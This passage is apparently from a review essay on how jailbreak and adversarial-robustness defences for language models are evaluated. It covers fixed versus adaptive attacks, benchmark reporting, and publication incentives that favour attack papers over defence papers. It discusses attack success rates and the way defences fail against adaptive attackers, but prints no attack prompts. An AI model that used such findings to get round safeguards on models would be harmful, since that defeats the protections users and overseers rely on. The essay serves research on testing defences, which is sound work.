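2. Attacks of the same type get the same number of queries. An attack with many variants gets fewer repeats of each.
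3. Defences qualify by how well they preserve the quality of ordinary answers, ranked against similar defences. CASCADE avoids a fixed cut-off because its quality score has no natural threshold.
4. Attacks keep the same query budgets when they face the defences.
5. Recommendations weigh security, answer quality and computing cost together.

CASCADE also gives the unaltered request the same number of tries as each attack. With 80 queries per request, the unaltered requests succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, more often than any of the four attacks that use a language model to write prompts. On GPT-4o, they succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of those attacks succeeded 87% of the time.

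The budgets range from 5 to 80 queries depending on the type of attack, so the rules allow comparisons within a type but not between types. The budgets cover only queries to the target model, not the computation an attack uses elsewhere.

CASCADE picked five attacks that worked well on undefended models and ran them against the defences. Its most secure combination of defences cut the attacks' success by 97.4% on average on two older models, and by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini with a new set of requests. But both tests used the same five attacks, and nobody had adapted them to the defences. The second test shows that the result carries over to other models and requests, but not that the defences would stop an attacker who knows about them. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, defences with similar near-perfect results usually failed against attacks adapted to them.

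CASCADE acknowledges this limitation but argues that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. It adds that if researchers picked attacks separately for each defence, critics could accuse them of choosing the ones that made that defence look bad.

### Comparable or rigorous

That defence of fixed attacks has some force, because adapting the attack to each defence makes results harder to compare. Write *r* for a defence's true robust accuracy and *u* for the accuracy that a test measures. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so *u* is higher than *r* by some amount *g*. For two defences A and B,

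*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub> = (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) + (*g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>)

The measured difference between two defences equals the true difference only if the test overstates both by the same amount. Using the same attack on both does not guarantee this. If defence A's true accuracy under attack is 30% and defence B's is 40%, but A happens to disrupt the standard attack, the test might give A 60% and B 50%.

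Adaptive attacks make *g* smaller, but not equally for every defence. Suppose A is now the better defence, with a true accuracy of 40% against B's 30%. If an expert spends a month attacking A and gets its measured accuracy down to 42%, then spends an afternoon on B and gets it down to 50%, B will look better. The 42% still proves that A's accuracy is no higher than that, but it can't be used to rank A against B.

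RobustBench's restrictions are best understood as an attempt to keep the overstatement of robustness small and similar for every entry. They work fairly well for adversarially trained classifiers because these resemble one another. Jailbreak defences are more varied, including rewritten prompts, retrained models and separate filters, so there is little reason to expect a fixed set of prompts to overstate their robustness equally.

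Rankings make the problem worse. The model at the top has the highest *u*, so it is more likely than average to have a large *g*, even if nobody designed it to beat the test. If developers can also practise on the test, they will tend to find changes that increase *g*, which is often easier than increasing *r*.

### Reporting both

A benchmark can remove part of the conflict by standardising the attacker's procedure instead of the finished prompts. AutoAttack already follows the same steps for every classifier but searches for new changes to the input each time. A jailbreak benchmark could likewise test every defence with the same automated attacker, giving it the same query budget and a full description of the defence. He and colleagues came close to this when they ran the same static and adaptive attacks against several prompt injection defences and published both sets of results.

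A fixed procedure still has blind spots, as the model that fell from 18.5% to 7.4% showed. RobustBench's second column, which reports results under the best attack anyone has found, is worth copying. But when a model has the same figure in both columns, it can mean that experts tried hard to lower it and failed, or that nobody tried. A ranking based on the second column alone would favour models that attackers had ignored. Benchmarks could reduce this problem by recording who attacked each defence, with what access and for how long.

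Shared benchmarks can't rely on volunteers to supply outside evaluations. RobustML, an older website, listed defences alongside such evaluations but ran no standard attack of its own. The RobustBench team found that the site received too few evaluations to give a full picture of the field.

It makes sense to compare similar defences by the standard test, but to base any claim about how robust a defence is on its worst result. The adaptive figure will often be less precise, because adaptive attacks take more resources to run. With only 40 adaptive cases, the 7.5% attack success rate that He and colleagues reported against their own defence has a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%.

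## What publication rewards in attack and defence research

Researchers in this field mostly know how to test a defence properly. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini told the audience that they had become very good at it "if you try hard", yet kept publishing defences that were "broken by undergrads". One explanation is that careful testing does little to help a paper get published and may well hurt its chances. Most of the evidence for this is argument from experienced researchers, but some of their claims can be checked against numbers.

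### Attack papers are easy to start and easy to sell

Researchers can try old attacks on each newly released model. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that one new failure is often enough for an attack paper, whereas a defence has to keep working after attackers adapt to it. Zhang's example is research on how an attacker can tell which texts a model was trained on. This research surged after the GPT models came out, and a review found that many of the papers had weak tests. Nobody seems to have counted how many attack papers only rerun a known idea on a newer model.

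Javier Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, where teams competed for small gains in labelling photographs. Rando says the usual paper shows that a variant of a method that already worked succeeds 5% more often. Researchers still test defences with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors, which suggests that the successors taught them little. Rando would still welcome jailbreaks that defeat a defence with a serious claim to robustness or explore a new kind of product.

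Colleagues replied that authors are bad at judging the importance of their own work, and that even small advances attract newcomers who may later make large ones. Rando mostly accepts both points but would rather direct those newcomers to more promising problems. These are all opinions, but they come from people who read a lot of jailbreak papers.

Extreme numbers also make a good abstract, whether an attack succeeds 95% of the time or a defence cuts the attack success rate to 1%. Carlini wrote in 2020 that the only way to get a defence accepted seemed to be to claim that it worked in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Half of the published success rates that *Jailbreak Foundry* tried to reproduce were above 90%. This could be because weaker attacks go unpublished, but it could also be because the target models were easy to attack. Distinguishing these explanations would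 require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, and no such comparison seems to exist.

### Authors and reviewers have little reason to attack a defence

A team that builds a defence must then try to break it, and if the team succeeds, it has nothing to publish. Carlini argues that authors are unlikely to find the time that strong attacks take when nobody requires them and the best possible outcome is a negative result. He doesn't accuse anyone of planning a bad test.

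The retests described earlier showed that the attacks authors ran on their own defences were usually far too weak, but they didn't measure the authors' motives. Inexperience could also produce weak attacks, though it can't be the whole explanation, because experienced attackers such as David Wagner have also published defences that others broke. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, also found little adaptive testing of defences when they examined 22 studies of attacks on AI agents, all of which had released code or data. They stress that this finding describes only the studies they selected.

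Reviewers could make up for weak tests if they had time to build attacks themselves. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) say that reviewers get several weeks, but that finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer. Reviewers are unpaid, though the best get free conference registration. Careless reviewers can in theory have their own submissions rejected, but conferences rarely enforce this. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. The submission count is measured, but the other claims come largely from experience, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they rely on anecdotes where they lack better evidence.

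For some defences, the main obstacle to breaking them during review is probably a lack of expertise rather than time. Carlini said in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that the defence from IEEE S&P 2024 took an hour or two to break. He has a long list of things he has broken before and looks for the pattern that a new defence fits. A reviewer with the same list could have broken the defence well before the deadline, but very few reviewers have one. Carlini thinks that, at least until recently, his papers had broken more image classifier defences than everyone else's combined. He attributes this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to it before other people do.

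### A refutation costs the original authors little

Journals can retract or correct a published paper, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences generally can't. They have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and they can't make authors withdraw one. Critics often turn to blog posts or social media threads, which the authors can dismiss because, unlike the paper, they haven't passed peer review.

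Schaeffer and colleagues report that a published critique of *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features*, a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist, has only 2% as many citations as the original. This is a single pair of papers, and the critique appeared in a much less prominent venue. The original also proposed an explanation, not a defence, so nobody had "broken" it in the usual sense. Whether researchers lose citations, funding or job offers when their defences are broken is an open question that citation records could partly answer.

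### 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers

To measure the balance between attack and defence research, Zhang took 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, mostly from leading security conferences, and sorted the papers they cite by main contribution. After excluding papers that were neither attacks nor defences and removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

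| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues (by subtraction) | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

The four main security conferences all published more attacks than defences, from 1.95 attacks per defence at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. Three of the largest machine learning conferences published more defences than attacks, with ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Computer vision conferences had by far the highest ratios, up to 17 at one of them. Zhang concludes that security venues favour attacks by custom, since the pattern holds across all four.

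These counts include only papers cited in 16 reviews, so they depend heavily on the reviews' subjects. A review of black-box attacks supplied 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while a review of certified robustness supplied 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the citations in Zhang's appendix total 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio falls to 1.10 without the black-box review and rises to 1.92 without the certified robustness review. The near balance at AI venues may also come largely from the certified robustness review, because researchers tend to publish certified defences at machine learning conferences.

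(The main text says that 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences, but the appendix shows 12.)

Some of the sorting is also debatable. Tools that stop face recognition systems from identifying people make a model fail, so Zhang counts them as attacks, but someone who uses one to protect their own photographs would call it a defence.

Zhang also found an average of 2.15 attacks per defence in a second group of surveys, based on the 15 that allowed a comparison. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites five attacks per defence and another cites five defences per attack, the ratios are 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6 even though the imbalances cancel out. Pooling the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1, which is still a clear majority of attacks.

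Even a full count of published papers couldn't show that reviewers prefer attacks. Suppose a conference publishes 40 attack papers and 20 defence papers. It may have received 200 attacks and 100 defences and accepted 20% of each, or it may have received 100 of each and accepted 40% of the attacks and 20% of the defences. The conference favours attacks only in the second case, and distinguishing the two cases requires data on rejected papers. Zhang acknowledges that the citations show how review articles represent the field, not what the field produces, and suggests classifying papers from a large publication database instead.

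### Why defences might lag, and what Zhang proposes

Besides the lower bar for novelty, Zhang suggests several reasons why researchers might prefer to work on attacks. Readers tend to treat a new weakness as a lasting discovery and a defence as a temporary repair. A university group can mount an attack in its laboratory, but a defence may need redesigned hardware or changes to a product that only a company can make. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, while attacks on their products appear in public. If that secrecy is common, published papers will make defence look rarer than it is. Zhang supports these reasons with examples from the reviews but doesn't measure any of them.

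The paper answers two objections. One is that attacks should come first, because researchers can't defend against failures they don't understand and may produce weak or misleading defences if they try. Zhang accepts this for new subjects. In older ones, such as adversarial examples, researchers have spent years mapping the threats, and yet the gap between attack and defence papers persisted and widened as the field grew. (It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang thinks this is because reviews take time to catch up with new papers.)

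The other objection is that the field already has plenty of defences and needs people to turn them into working products. Zhang partly agrees, and so wants support for deployment and maintenance as well as for new papers. But defences that exist only inside companies don't add to anyone else's knowledge.

Zhang proposes stronger public research on defences, more realistic tests, and a clearer route from a paper to a product. Zhang does not want fewer attacks, and leaves the design of specific incentives to later work. That is a large gap, because a conference that accepted more defence papers without checking them better would probably publish more broken defences.

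### Strict about results, lenient about tests

Zhang thinks defences face a stricter standard than attacks, because they have to work across many models without making those models less useful. Carlini thinks leading conferences accept far too many poorly tested defences. Both can be right, because reviewers can demand an impressive result without being able to check it.

Carlini wrote in a 2020 essay that reviewers reject good papers that claim a modest gain under a restricted threat model and accept papers that claim strong results under every threat model. He considers basically all claims of strong results under every threat model wrong.

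A made-up example shows how the two habits interact. Suppose 100 teams submit defences, and reviewers want to see at least 60% robust accuracy. Ten of the defences really reach that. Of the other 90 teams, 63 test properly and report a lower figure, and 27 use weak attacks and report 60% or more. Reviewers who go by the reported figure will reject the 63 papers that accurately report a weak defence and accept 37, of which 27, or 73%, are wrong. Demanding a higher figure can make this worse, because if no defence can really reach it, every paper they accept will be wrong.

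The two complaints may also describe different venues. Carlini was writing about ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where Zhang's counts show slightly more defences than attacks. Zhang's imbalance is largest at security conferences. Perhaps reviewers are too lenient with defences at machine learning conferences and too strict with them at security conferences. But IEEE S&P, a security conference, accepted the defence with the impossible MNIST result, and citation counts don't measure how strict reviewers were. Retesting a random sample of accepted and rejected defences from both kinds of conference would test this explanation much better.

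Authors get their publication before their defence faces the most severe testing. A defence may get a few hours of scrutiny before acceptance and weeks of expert attack afterwards.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

The review by Evertz and colleagues covers 72 papers, all accepted by leading conferences, so it gives some idea of what peer reviewers let through. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine problems. Two of them assessed each paper, and these pairs settled all but 25 of the 648 decisions between themselves. The counts below include papers where a problem was present, partly present or likely.

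| Problem | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Test data that the model may have seen in training | 47 | 10 |
| Findings extended to models nobody tested | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs cut short because the model couldn't read them in full | 24 | 10 |
| One fixed or poorly suited prompt for every model | 23 | 5 |
| A model that relies on irrelevant features of the data | 22 | 2 |
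| Training data from the internet, unchecked for tampering | 20 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels or verdicts from a language model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text that other models wrote | at least 10 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one problem. Authors discussed only 41 of the roughly 261 problems that were present or likely present (15.71%).

Only about half of these papers concern the safety or security of the models themselves. On average, the papers in that half clearly had just under two of the nine problems. The "likely" cases are also uncertain, and they include more than half of the papers with possible leaks of test data. Evertz and colleagues checked seven models and found no sign that they had memorised one popular public dataset.

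Incentives explain authors' silence about some problems better than others. An author who admits that a result may not hold for other models gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. But stating which version of GPT-4 was used takes only a few words and doesn't make the result look worse, yet none of the 62 papers discussed the omission. Habit or lack of awareness seems a more likely cause in this case, and conferences could probably fix it by asking for the version on the submission form. Authors were most open about unchecked labels from language models, which they discussed in nine of 15 cases.

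### More papers than anyone can check

AI tools are making it quicker to write a paper, which adds to the pressure on reviewers. Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that from 1 October the preprint server arXiv would temporarily limit each person to two submissions a month while it worked out new rules. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

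Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. One month is too short to judge the cap, and a limit on individuals does little to reduce a large volume of papers from people who each submit one or two.

These totals cover every subject on the server, so they can't show how fast research on attacks and defences is growing. Prachee Avasthi's *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* (2026) gives the closest figure, which is that submissions to the server's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Avasthi opposes the cap because it ties the pace of publication to volunteer moderators' available time. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. A cap might encourage authors to combine several thin papers into one, but it gives them no new reason to attack their own defence.

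### Remedies, tried and untried

Releasing code is the most widely tried remedy, and it helps people rebuild attacks and retest defences. But Baek and colleagues warn that public files may be incomplete or may not run, as *AutoAdvExBench* found with most of the papers it examined. Releasing working code also makes a defence easier to refute, so voluntary release puts the most open authors at a disadvantage. To remove that disadvantage, a conference would have to require working code from everyone.

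Conferences could also appoint independent attackers to test a defence before accepting it. This would take the job away from the authors, who have the least reason to do it well. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each conference receives 50 to 100 defence submissions. Spending one day of expert work on each would take 50 to 100 working days, and there are few experts. AI agents could make the first attempt, and experts could then concentrate on the defences that survived.

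No major conference appears to have tried this. ICLR does let outsiders comment on submissions during review, which is a weaker version of the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues say that in 2025 Schaeffer showed that a submission had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees a group of reviewers, rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the decision and selected the paper for special recognition. This is the critic's account, but it suggests that a public comment has little influence.

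Rewards for retests have a longer history. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published work, began at ICLR in 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official track of that year's conference, the first time it would have a dedicated place inside a major conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also gives accepted reproducibility studies a certificate. There is no good evidence yet on whether any of these measures has changed how authors test their work.

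Checking a defence's reported robustness takes a new attack, because repeating the original test repeats any mistake in it. If a paper reports 60% robust accuracy because its attack was too weak, anyone who runs the same code will get 60% again, and the result will seem confirmed.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want a conference track for refutations, including criticism of results that can be reproduced. Each accepted critique would link to the paper it criticises, and the original authors would take part in the review. The proposal is modelled on the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, when it decided that its ordinary reviewing gave people too little reason to work on either. The proposal was published at NeurIPS in 2025, and the reproducibility track is the closest the conference has come to adopting it since.

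One objection is that ordinary tracks already accept good critiques. They have accepted the best-known retests of defences, but those usually had to break many defences at once, and a short, correct refutation of a single paper has no obvious venue. Another objection is that refutations can be wrong. A critique of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, an image classifier defence, first claimed that the defence was not robust, but the critics then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Letting the original team respond before a critique is published would catch some of these mistakes.

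Corrections would take little effort by comparison. Almost all the teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke accepted the result, so a conference could have added a note to those papers without settling a dispute. Workshops at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020 invited authors to correct their earlier papers, but these corrections were voluntary and separate from the original publications.

Credit for negative results would help the 63 honest teams in the example above. Carlini also wants conferences to accept defences that achieve something small but real in a narrow threat model. Conferences occasionally do this. In 2018, ICLR accepted the defence that claimed only 16% accuracy under attack.

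Researchers who try and fail to break a defence also need credit, or most published retests will continue to be successful attacks. The proposed refutations track would do little to help them, because its reviewers would favour submissions that change what the field believes. When experts attack a defence for a month and fail to break it, few people change their minds, but the result is much better evidence of robustness than anything its creators can produce.
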